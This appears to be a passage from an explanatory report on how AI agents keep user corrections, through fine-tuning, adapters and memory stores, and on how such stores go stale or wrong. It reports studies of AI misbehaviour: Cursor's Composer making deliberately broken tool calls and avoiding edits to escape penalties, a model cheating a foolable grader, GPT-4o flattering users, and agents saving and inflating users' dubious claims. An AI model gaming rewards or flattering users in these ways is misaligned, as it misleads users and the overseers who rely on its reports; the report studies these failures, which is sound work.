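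These results are promising, but they don't yet show that training would solve the consultant's problem. A preference for casual writing affects nearly every sentence, so the model can learn it from every exchange, whereas currency codes come up only when there are amounts. A model can also beat its old version in a comparison without following a rule each time it applies. In the first experiment, the same model also played the user and judged the answers.

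### Does the model forget other things?

Fine-tuning a model on one thing can damage its other abilities, because it changes weights that the model also uses for other work. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Kleine Buening and colleagues found a clear case while checking their own method. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train a small model on other chatbots' answers from about 14,000 real conversations. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.9 to 73.2 percent, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 58.1 to 51.2 percent. Some of the answers came from older and weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so the training data included bad examples. Their own method, which used the users' replies in the same conversations, left the knowledge score unchanged and raised the instruction score slightly,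 but the model trained this way got a little worse at mathematics and programming.

Training on good examples can also cause forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn. With supervised fine-tuning, the model got worse at each skill once training moved to the next, but with the student-teacher method it kept all three. They attribute the difference to the student-teacher method correcting the model's own drafts, which changes the model less than training it on text written by someone else. In another test, they took a model that normally reasons at length and trained it on medical answers that contained no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning shortened its responses by 29 percent and lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent, while the student-teacher method raised accuracy to 43.7 percent.

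The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training and took about four times as long. It also depends on the model learning well from examples in its prompt: a model with 3 billion weights did worse with it than with supervised training, one with 7 billion did 4 points better, and one with 14 billion did 7 points better. Some forgetting remained. The student also copied phrases that made sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", even when it had no text. The researchers suppressed these phrases by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training, which they call a heuristic fix.

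### Can a developer edit one fact?

Knowledge editing is meant to avoid all this by changing only the weights that hold a particular fact. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on where those weights are. One hypothesis places facts in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each of these layers has two matrices of weights, K and V. Each row of K responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of V makes certain next words more likely. If this hypothesis is right, an editor could find the row of K that responds to a client's name and change the matching row of V. A rival hypothesis is that attention, which moves information between tokens, plays the main role, and other work traces facts to circuits that run through both.

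Even a perfect fact editor would be the wrong tool for most corrections. It could target "The Singapore client's finance director is now Ms. Tan" because that correction has a specific subject and answer. But "Put the currency code next to every amount" covers every client and every amount, and the model has to recognize a client report before it can apply the rule. Stephan and colleagues note that most editing research deals with errors of fact or reasoning, and that editors are designed to make changes that apply only in a small neighborhood around the edit.

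Ordinary training can also add facts if the examples have the right form. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model answered 9 percent of questions fully correctly after training on raw articles about the disasters, 80 percent after training on questions and answers about them, and 89 percent after training with the student-teacher method. A model that always had the right article in its prompt reached 91 percent. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, question-and-answer training reached 80 percent and the student-teacher method reached 98 percent.

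### When a trained correction spreads too far

If the firm trains only on client reports, every example contains currency codes. A model that learned "write codes in client reports" and one that learned "always write codes" would have equally low losses, and the second rule is simpler. The firm might discover which rule its model learned only when the model added codes to a quotation from a contract.

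Stephan and colleagues set out to prevent this. Their method, C3PO, starts from a single sentence of feedback, such as a request not to use emojis in e-mails to the user's boss. GPT-4 writes prompts to which the feedback applies and others that merely look related. For the currency rule, the first group might include "Draft the quarterly report for our Singapore client" and the second "Write an internal memo about travel costs". A third group comes from a general collection of prompts and has nothing to do with the feedback. The researchers used 960 prompts of each kind. The model answers all of them, then revises its answers to the first group to follow the feedback. Training combines three losses:

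L_C3PO = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ L_SFT(nearly in scope)

The first term trains the model to prefer its revised answers. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train it to keep giving its original answers where the feedback doesn't apply.

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback and scored each answer against the untrained model's. In the first column below, 1 means the new answers followed the feedback much better, and 0 means nothing changed. The second column measures change in either direction where the feedback didn't apply, so it should be close to 0.

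| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Context distillation | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Context distillation with counterexamples | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference pairs alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Preference training without counterexamples changed the model's responses more where the feedback didn't apply than it improved them where it did. Adding counterexamples cut the unwanted change from 0.52 to 0.15 and improved the intended one. Writing the rule in the prompt worked best where the rule applied, but it affected other responses almost as badly as training without counterexamples. The prompt result may be out of date, since the study used a small model from 2023 and newer models are probably better at ignoring irrelevant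 instructions. GPT-4 wrote many of the test prompts and did most of the scoring.

Even a well-resourced laboratory can miss this kind of spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to the training of its optional "Nerdy" personality, where the reward happened to favor answers containing such creatures. OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. The habit remained strongest in Nerdy conversations, which produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Model-written text containing goblins then went into the training data for later models. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

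In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied why some behaviors spread beyond the prompt they were trained under and others don't. They trained 120 small models to show one of four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts, and then tested the models under other prompts. A behavior spread more widely when the training prompt was close to the model's default character, such as "You are a helpful assistant", than when it put the model in an unusual role. The correlation between this closeness and how widely the behavior spread was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

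They also found a way to keep the behavior from spreading to other prompts. During training, they penalized any change in how the model answered without a system prompt. Without the penalty, a Qwen model trained under the "helpful assistant" prompt mentioned goblins in 56 percent of answers under that prompt and 39 percent under others. With it, the figures were 61 and 4.5 percent. Mixing the model's old answers into the training data worked about as well. As with C3PO, a developer has to train on cases where a correction doesn't apply in order to limit it.

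A firm could use this by training the currency rule under a special prompt for client reports. But its software would then have to recognize a client report and load the prompt, which is the kind of selection that training was supposed to make unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested whether a model can infer from the task when a correction applies. They did find that after a round of goblin training with no system prompt, the sycophancy they then trained under other prompts spread more widely than it otherwise would have. Corrections may therefore become harder to confine as a firm trains in more of them.

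The usual ways of making training gentler don't solve the problem. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users in one field and measured the same behavior in others. The two rates followed a line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate in the training field, p_out is the rate in another field, Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and α and β are the line's intercept and slope (this β is unrelated to the one in DPO). With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 84 percent of medical questions would also give them to about 54 percent of home-repair questions. Weaker training that lowered the first rate to 50 percent would lower the second to 31 percent. Shorter or milder training mostly moves a model along the line, so it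 reduces the spread to other fields by teaching the model less in the training field.

The rank of the adapter made little difference to the slope. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice but not for flattery, which spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. It is unclear whether a formatting rule would spread like unsafe advice or like flattery. Some of the spread is also too odd to anticipate. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on outdated names for birds began to behave more generally as if it were the 19th century.

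### Learning from everyone's reactions

Companies with many users can train on how people react to a model's work without asking anyone to state a rule. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its Composer model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the new version before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

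These gains are real but small, and each required more data than any single firm could provide. They also give little evidence about whether a model learns particular corrections. The training system turns a dissatisfied message into a reward, which is a single number, so the consultant's sentence about currency codes only lowers the score of the whole report. If other users find the codes fussy, their reactions will cancel out the consultant's.

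Models also find ways to earn the reward without doing the work. Cursor initially discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar side effect from a different cause. Some training tasks required the agent to question a simulated customer, and it began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations too. Adding two graders that penalized the agent for asking needless questions and withholding answers reduced the problem.

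Zhao and colleagues' penalty also reduced cheating. When they trained a model on programming problems with a grader it could fool, it cheated on about half of them. Adding the penalty cut that to 0.2 percent and kept nearly all of the improvement in the model's honest solutions.

People's reactions can be a poor guide. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with changes that included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The company's tests had looked good, and users who tried the model before release had liked it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a similar risk with "Love" reactions. A model trained to predict these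 reactions accurately forecast how users had responded to ten past updates (r = 0.95), but the paper warns that the model's score, used alone, would mostly reward a positive tone.

### Reading, deleting and moving a trained correction

The firm can't read a rule in an adapter as it can a line in a memory file, because the adapter consists of millions of numbers with no separate entry for each lesson. It has to test the adapter to learn what it does, and will find only the side effects it thinks to test for. For example, OpenAI saw goblin mentions rise in November 2025 but didn't connect the rise to the Nerdy personality until after it released GPT-5.4 several months later.

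Deleting a correction is easy if it has its own adapter. If a company has trained 50 corrections into one adapter, it has to retrain the adapter without the unwanted correction's examples or train the opposite behavior on top. Kleine Buening and colleagues' flipped preference shows that training the opposite behavior can work, but this replaces one behavior with another, and any side effects of the first may remain. A company can also go back to an earlier version of the whole model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. That took about 24 hours and also removed everything else in the update.

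OpenAI had full control of its models' weights, but both times it needed a quick fix, written instructions were the fastest way to correct the model. It changed GPT-4o's system prompt the night before it began the rollback. It had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the source of the goblins, so it added an instruction against them to Codex, its coding agent.

An adapter works only with the model it was trained for. The matrices B and A adjust particular numbers in W, and in a new model W contains different numbers and often has a different size. When the firm changes models, it has to train the correction again and repeat its tests, so it should keep the examples and a plain statement of the rule. The firm may not be the one that decides to change. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that even Cursor, which built Composer on another company's open model, is now training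 new models from scratch. The firm can simply copy a line in a memory file, though the new model may follow it more or less reliably than the old one did.

Testing is also the largest burden of giving each user a personal model. Storing 1,000 adapters of 26 megabytes each takes only 26 gigabytes, but each adapter produces a slightly different model that could have forgotten something or learned unwanted behavior. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could deliberately steer their model toward unsafe behavior, because the method can't distinguish harmful preferences from harmless ones.

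### When does a correction belong in the weights?

A correction trained into the weights has two advantages. The agent doesn't have to search for it, which matters most for formatting rules. It also takes up no room in the context window, so compaction can't remove it, and subagents that run on the same model have it too.

These advantages are small for a single rule. The currency rule is about a dozen words long, and a memory file delivers it without any search. The advantages grow when a lesson is too long or too subtle to write down, such as a house style that editors recognize but can't fully describe. Training on thousands of corrected reports may convey that style better than any list of rules.

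The evidence doesn't yet show that a trained rule prevents more repeat violations than a written one. Stephan and colleagues found that the written rule produced the larger improvement where it applied. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that training matched or slightly beat a written description of the user. Neither study followed an agent through long tasks, where written rules seem to lose their effect and a trained habit might last longer. The comparison between fine-tuning a model and changing a default in a hospital's prescribing system therefore remains unproven.

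A correction shared by many users is a better candidate for training, because a large group can supply enough examples and spread the cost of training and testing. The correction should also be stable, because each change requires retraining, and the users should agree on it, because one set of weights can't suit both a department that wants currency codes and one that wants symbols. "Don't claim that the tests passed if you didn't run them" meets all of these conditions, and a model's developer should train it in for everyone. The currency rule might qualify at a bank where thousands of people write client reports to one standard, but not at the consultant's firm, where a partner may change the house style next year.

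A bank that tries this kind of training should test three versions: the trained model, the original model with a one-line rule, and the trained model with the same rule. Each should write 50 new client reports and 50 documents in which codes don't belong, such as internal memos and letters that quote a contract. The first set measures how often the correction fails, and the second measures how often the model uses codes where it shouldn't. If the original model with the rule does as well on both sets as the trained versions, the bank doesn't need the training.

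## What happens when a stored correction is wrong, outdated or too broad?

Storage preserves bad corrections as well as good ones. In tests on 16 models, agents relied on a user's dubious claim about twice as often in later sessions if they had saved it. Agents also keep using outdated information and apply one person's preferences to other people's work. Developers can limit the damage by recording who gave each correction, when they gave it and what it was for, and by marking old rules as replaced instead of leaving them active.

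### When the user is wrong

Suppose the consultant tells the agent, "The code for Singapore dollars is SIN. Use that from now on." The correct code is SGD. If the agent goes along with this, it produces one bad report, but if it also saves the rule, it will repeat the error in every later report for Singapore, and nothing in those sessions will show how the error arose.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, call this persistent sycophancy, meaning that the agent accepts a user's claim, writes it down and relies on the note later. They tested the 16 models in two personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which both keep notes on their users. The user made a claim in a first session of five messages. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new session, so the claim could carry over only through notes the agent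 had chosen to write. In one task, the user insisted that throwing things away is never right and recommended a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as a preference. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent's advice was to catalog every item.

The benchmark has 100 claims, each phrased in four ways and introduced at four paces, which makes 1,600 tasks. A judge model scored whether the later answers supported the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it further. The failure rate is the average of these four measures.

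Averaged over the models, agents saved the claim in 48 percent of tasks with Hermes-Agent and 32 percent with OpenClaw. OpenClaw saved 77 percent of claims phrased as procedures for future tasks but only 7 percent of those phrased as opinions. Corrections usually sound like procedures, so agents are especially likely to save them, even when they are wrong.

Later answers failed 68.1 percent of the time when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6 percent when it hadn't. The second figure is well above zero because a model can arrive at the same view without any note. Part of the difference is because some models both save more and agree more. Among runs with the same model and agent software, the failure rate was 25.3 points higher when the claim had been saved. The judge could also read the saved notes while scoring, which may have helped it spot traces of the claim. Most of the claims were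 preferences or social judgments, half of them graded against the top comment on an advice forum, so some of the failures are debatable. Agents may handle plainer errors, such as a wrong currency code, differently.

Newer models do much better. With Hermes-Agent, GPT-5.5 failed 71 percent of the time and GPT-6 Sol failed 15 percent of the time. But the latest models from four developers still failed 40.8 percent of the time with a saved claim, compared with 16.8 percent without one.

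Agents also changed the claims as they wrote them down. In 38.8 percent of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled preference or a fact. In 25 percent, the note left out that the claim came from the user. An agent that reads the note in a later session then has no reason to doubt it. Other people can also plant entries in an agent's memory, which is another reason to record where each entry came from.

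### Undoing a saved claim

Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. Some of the comparisons covered all tasks, and others only those whose later questions stayed on the same subject as the claim:

| Remedy | Tasks | Failures, Hermes-Agent | Failures, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two turns of editing the notes | All | 35.3% → 29.9% | 36.5% → 30.9% |
| Weak warning before saving | All | 35.3% → 33.6% | 36.5% → 34.3% |
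| Strong instruction against saving | All | 35.3% → 29.3% | 36.5% → 29.9% |
| Two turns of retracting the claim in conversation | Same subject | 36.3% → 33.6% | 37.9% → 35.1% |
| Two turns of editing the notes | Same subject | 36.3% → 30.3% | 37.9% → 31.6% |
| Two turns of telling the agent to treat all notes as unverified | Same subject | 36.3% → 27.8% | 37.9% → 29.4% |

The improvements look small partly because MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in only 22.8 percent of its runs with Hermes-Agent. It also failed in 30 percent of the other runs, so removing notes alone could not bring the failure rate much below that. Editing the notes therefore removed practically all of the harm that saving the claim had added, whereas retracting the claim in conversation removed less than half.

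After the two turns of editing, 75.2 percent of the saved claims were still in the notes. The figure may be so high because the researchers looked for the claim's content, so a note saying that the user had withdrawn the claim could still count as containing it. Either way, a user who asks an agent to forget something should open the file and check.

A strong instruction before saving worked about as well as editing afterwards, cutting the share of saved claims from 22.8 to 14.2 percent. But a firm that forbade saving altogether would lose the good corrections too, as would one that told the agent to distrust all its notes. Mao and colleagues didn't measure how much useful personalization survived.

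### When circumstances change

A correction can also be right when the user gives it and wrong a year later. When the firm changes its house style, the consultant might say, "Stop using currency codes and state the currency once at the top," which plainly contradicts the old rule. But if the consultant says only, "We've switched to the new template," the software has to infer that the currency rule no longer applies.

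*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases in which new information overturns an old memory without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The researchers first asked whether the old belief still held. They then made a request that assumed it did, such as for a bicycle maintenance plan, and finally an ordinary request that depended on the change, such as for a plan for the week's commute.

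Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models tested, answered 55.2 percent of the questions correctly. In the easier half of the cases, it identified 92 percent of outdated beliefs when asked directly, but challenged only 30 percent of the questions that assumed the old belief was still true. A model may therefore identify the currency rule as obsolete when asked about it, but still follow the rule when a user requests "the usual report with the codes". Newer, stronger models may do better.

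Dedicated memory software mostly didn't solve the problem. With LightMem, the best of the existing systems, the search found the new information for 77.5 percent of the first two kinds of question, but the agent often answered from the old entry. The failure began when the new information arrived. LightMem's search found the old entry in 60.5 percent of cases, but the software marked only 3.3 percent of those entries as needing an update. Both versions stayed in the store, and when the researchers asked directly about the old belief, the old version came first in the search results 88 percent of the time.

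Chao and colleagues then wrote a prototype, CUPMem, that settles such conflicts when it stores new information. For each older entry that might be affected, a language model decides whether to keep it, replace it, or mark it as stale or unresolved. With CUPMem, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 68 percent on the benchmark, up from 8.7 percent. However, the same team designed both the benchmark and the prototype, and the gain was smallest on ordinary requests, which matter most for corrections. On those requests, CUPMem succeeded in only 32 percent of the easier cases and 43 percent of the harder ones.

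Replacing one rule may leave behind others that depend on it. For example, the agent might have noted that tables in client reports need a wider column because of the currency rule. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, link each memory to those that depend on it. When new evidence replaces a memory, the software marks its dependents as needing verification or as useful only for history, and leaves similar but independent entries alone. On 300 test questions, switching this off raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers supplied the links themselves, and finding them in ordinary notes is probably the harder part.

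### When the correction was meant for one task

Software can misjudge how long a correction should last. If it discards a lasting correction as temporary, the user has to repeat it. Storing a temporary correction as a lasting rule can do more harm. An agent that stores "Leave the codes out of this table" as a lasting rule may wrongly omit the codes from later tables until somebody notices, and the user may not guess the cause.

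*MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab that sorts feedback by how long it should last. The software goes through recent sessions in the background and looks for messages in which the user corrected the agent. It puts each correction into one of three classes:

- Task-temporary feedback applies only to the current job, like the remark about the table. The software doesn't store it as a new memory.
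- Scenario-specific feedback applies under certain conditions, and the software stores those conditions with it. "Put the currency code next to every amount in client reports" belongs here.
- Long-term feedback applies generally, like "Always write to me in English."

The software then retrieves related entries and decides whether to add a new entry, update or delete an existing one, or do nothing. Even temporary feedback can lead to a deletion. For example, if an earlier session wrongly stored "no codes in tables" as a lasting rule, a later complaint can prompt the software to remove it.

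The developers tested other parts of MindMemOS but published no separate score for this sorting. TellOnce provides better evidence that software can do this sorting, because it successfully kept one-task instructions out of its library.

A rule can also be applied to too many people. *MemSyco-Bench* gives the example of a user who likes to decide quickly once there is a workable option. An agent that applies this preference to a shared decision imposes one person's habit on everyone involved. A saved claim can affect questions on other subjects too. When Mao and colleagues moved the later questions to a different subject, agents failed 43.4 percent of the time with a saved claim and 17.8 percent of the time without one. Written rules can thus spread too far, just as trained ones can spread to documents the user never had in mind. But a user can narrow a written rule by adding a phrase such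 as "in client reports".

### When two users disagree

When the consultant wants currency codes and a colleague wants symbols, both corrections are valid, so a store should keep both, as Decision Context does.

Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, tested what happens when many people share a store. Simulated users told agents what file name, date format and section order to use in a summary document, and one kind of markup to avoid, but only in the first of three rounds. With a shared store, the agents followed at most 15 percent of these preferences in the later rounds, hardly more than the 11 percent they followed with no memory. The researchers' own system, MIXUA, files each lesson under one user, one agent, one user-agent pair, or everyone. With MIXUA, the agents followed 80 to 90 percent.

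Filing by user alone preserved only 37 percent of the preferences, because the same user could want different things from different agents, such as shorter replies from a wordy one. But separating everything would have kept agents from sharing what they had learned about the work. Agents completed 72 percent of tasks without memory, 77.6 percent when each combination of user and agent had a private store, and 85.5 percent with one shared store. MIXUA again did best, completing up to 89.8 percent. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes the same basic division, in which agents share lessons about tasks but keep preferences with each user.

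Some disagreements have to be settled by deciding who has authority. *LatticeMind* (2026), which covers several agents writing to one memory, lets an official policy replace an outdated note. When two valid plans conflict, it keeps both visible and has the agents plan again. The consultant's firm could make the same distinction. A partner's ruling on house style would replace everyone's notes on the subject, but if two consultants just have different tastes, each consultant's preferences would apply to their own reports.

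If the two consultants write a report together, the store may not contain an answer. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) collects 541 such cases, including people who keep taking up and dropping a habit and sources that contradict each other. The agent should ask in these cases, because any rule it picked would be a guess.

### Errors that outlive the rule

Deleting a bad rule doesn't delete the work the agent did while following it. Suppose the consultant discovers the mistake about "SIN" and removes the rule, but ten old reports still use the wrong code. If the agent reads them to learn how the firm writes amounts, it may infer the same rule again and save it.

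Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They studied agents that learn from their own experience, not from users. Some stored raw records of what they had done and whether it worked, others stored guidance that a model had inferred from those records, such as rules and summaries, and some stored both. Three models practiced household, shopping and science tasks in simulated environments over ten rounds, then attempted new ones. A fourth design kept only the records. It wrote fresh guidance when a task seemed to need it and threw the guidance away afterwards. The averages over all nine combinations of model and environment were:

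| What the agent kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Inferred guidance | 49.0% |
| Records and inferred guidance | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Memory usually helped, so the paper's title is too strong. But adding stored guidance to the records lowered success in seven of the nine combinations, and in a few cases agents did worse with memory than without it. ExpeL, an older method that stores inferred rules, cut one model's success rate on household tasks from 29.3 to 7.2 percent.

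In four of the combinations, the researchers also compared storing the temporary guidance with discarding it. Discarding it was better in all four, by 3 to 28 points. This suggests that the guidance was useful for the task it was written for and less reliable elsewhere.

The evidence that suspect guidance leads to more suspect guidance is weaker. Guidance inferred from work done under a suspect rule was more often suspect in most of the settings examined, but harder tasks could have produced the same pattern. In a small direct test on 30 tasks, an agent completed 23 percent without any stored skills, 40 percent with correct ones and 20 percent with incorrect ones, which is about one task fewer than with none.

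A user's correction differs from guidance an agent has inferred, because the user has stated the rule and expects it to last. But software usually rewrites the correction before storing it, and the rewritten version is itself an inference. Storing the user's original words beside it lets someone check the rule against what the user said.

Repeatedly rewriting a summary can also preserve errors or bring them back. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrote a summary of its situation after every step. One summary wrongly placed the agent in a bathroom and said a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The next summary corrected the room but not the pot. Later the wrong room came back. The claim about the pot survived several more updates, became vague and finally disappeared without being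 corrected. The researchers chose this episode to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how common such errors are. Still, it is a reason to store corrections as separate entries that a person or program can check one by one, instead of as sentences in a summary that a model keeps rewriting.

### How to maintain a store of corrections

A useful entry contains more than the rule. For the currency correction, it might look like this after the house style has changed:

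```
Rule:       Put the currency code next to every amount.
Applies to: client reports
Said by:    the consultant, March 3
Words used: "Put the currency code next to every amount in client reports."
Status:     replaced September 1 by "State the currency once at the top"
Decided by: the partner in charge of house style
```

The name and date help settle later conflicts, and the original words protect against a bad paraphrase. Because of the status line, the software does not give this rule to an agent as a current instruction. NASA's lessons database lacked such upkeep, since nobody reviewed its entries after adding them.

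Software can do part of this work between sessions. MindMemOS has a process called dreaming that compares entries about the same person or thing, merges duplicates and moves replaced entries to an archive. If it cannot determine which entry is newer, it links the two instead of archiving one. On a test of contradictory facts, dreaming with GPT-5 mini archived 22.5 percent of the entries and raised accuracy from 54.5 to 58.5 percent.

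That test counted the newest statement as true, even when it was false. In one example, the store held the fact that Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for the manga *Rurouni Kenshin* and a later, false statement that he is famous for the cartoon *The Fairly OddParents*. Dreaming made the system give the false answer, which the benchmark marked as correct. Keeping the newest statement is usually sensible for preferences, but with facts it would let the consultant's "SIN" replace a correct "SGD". The software should therefore check a factual correction against a reliable source before it replaces anything.

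Expiry dates are simple but crude. They suit a rule about a temporary template, which can end on a known day, but not the currency rule, which holds until someone changes the house style. Another option is to give information less weight as it ages. The software in *More Memory, Worse Agents* did this with past results when choosing how to use its records. It worked best when a result lost half its weight after about 350 time steps, and worse when that took about 35 steps or when results never lost weight. The pattern wasn't consistent across all the settings tried, and the software was choosing between methods, not applying rules from users. For most corrections, scheduling a review is safer than letting the rule expire automatically.

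The user is usually the best reviewer, but few people will read through a long file of corrections every month. The software can instead prompt a review when a new correction contradicts an old one, when a user overrides a rule, or when a rule is about to affect a new kind of document. It can then show the entry with its source and ask whether the entry still holds.

Sometimes it is best to give the agent no rule. CUPMem withholds unresolved entries so that the agent can't treat an old default as current. Decision Context does the same when two conflicting rules are tied. The agent then relies on the request alone or asks the user, which takes the user a moment but avoids presenting an error to the agent as an instruction.

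### The cost of removing too much

A store can also forget useful things. *More Memory, Worse Agents* tested a version of AutoRefine, a system that regularly deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the lessons that agents have used at least three times. It did better than plain stored guidance in one of six comparisons, equally well in one and worse in four. AutoRefine also searches for and writes lessons differently, so deletion may not be to blame, but its scoring rule shows how pruning can go wrong:

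score ≈ (successes / uses) × log(1 + uses)

A lesson used three times with three successes scores 1 × log 4 ≈ 1.39. One used 50 times with 25 successes scores 0.5 × log 51 ≈ 1.97. The software would delete the first lesson sooner, even though it has always worked and the second fails half the time. A correction about year-end reports would also be at risk of deletion because it is used only once a year, even if it prevents the firm's most expensive mistake.

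Deleting a withdrawn preference can cause trouble too. In a case study in *HabitusMem* (2026), a user had withdrawn a preference, and several possible answers restated it in different words. The memory system could recognize them only because it had kept the preference, marked as retracted, to compare them with. The consultant's firm should likewise keep the old currency rule in an archive. If the agent later reads a hundred old reports full of currency codes, it can see from the archived entry that the firm dropped the practice on purpose.
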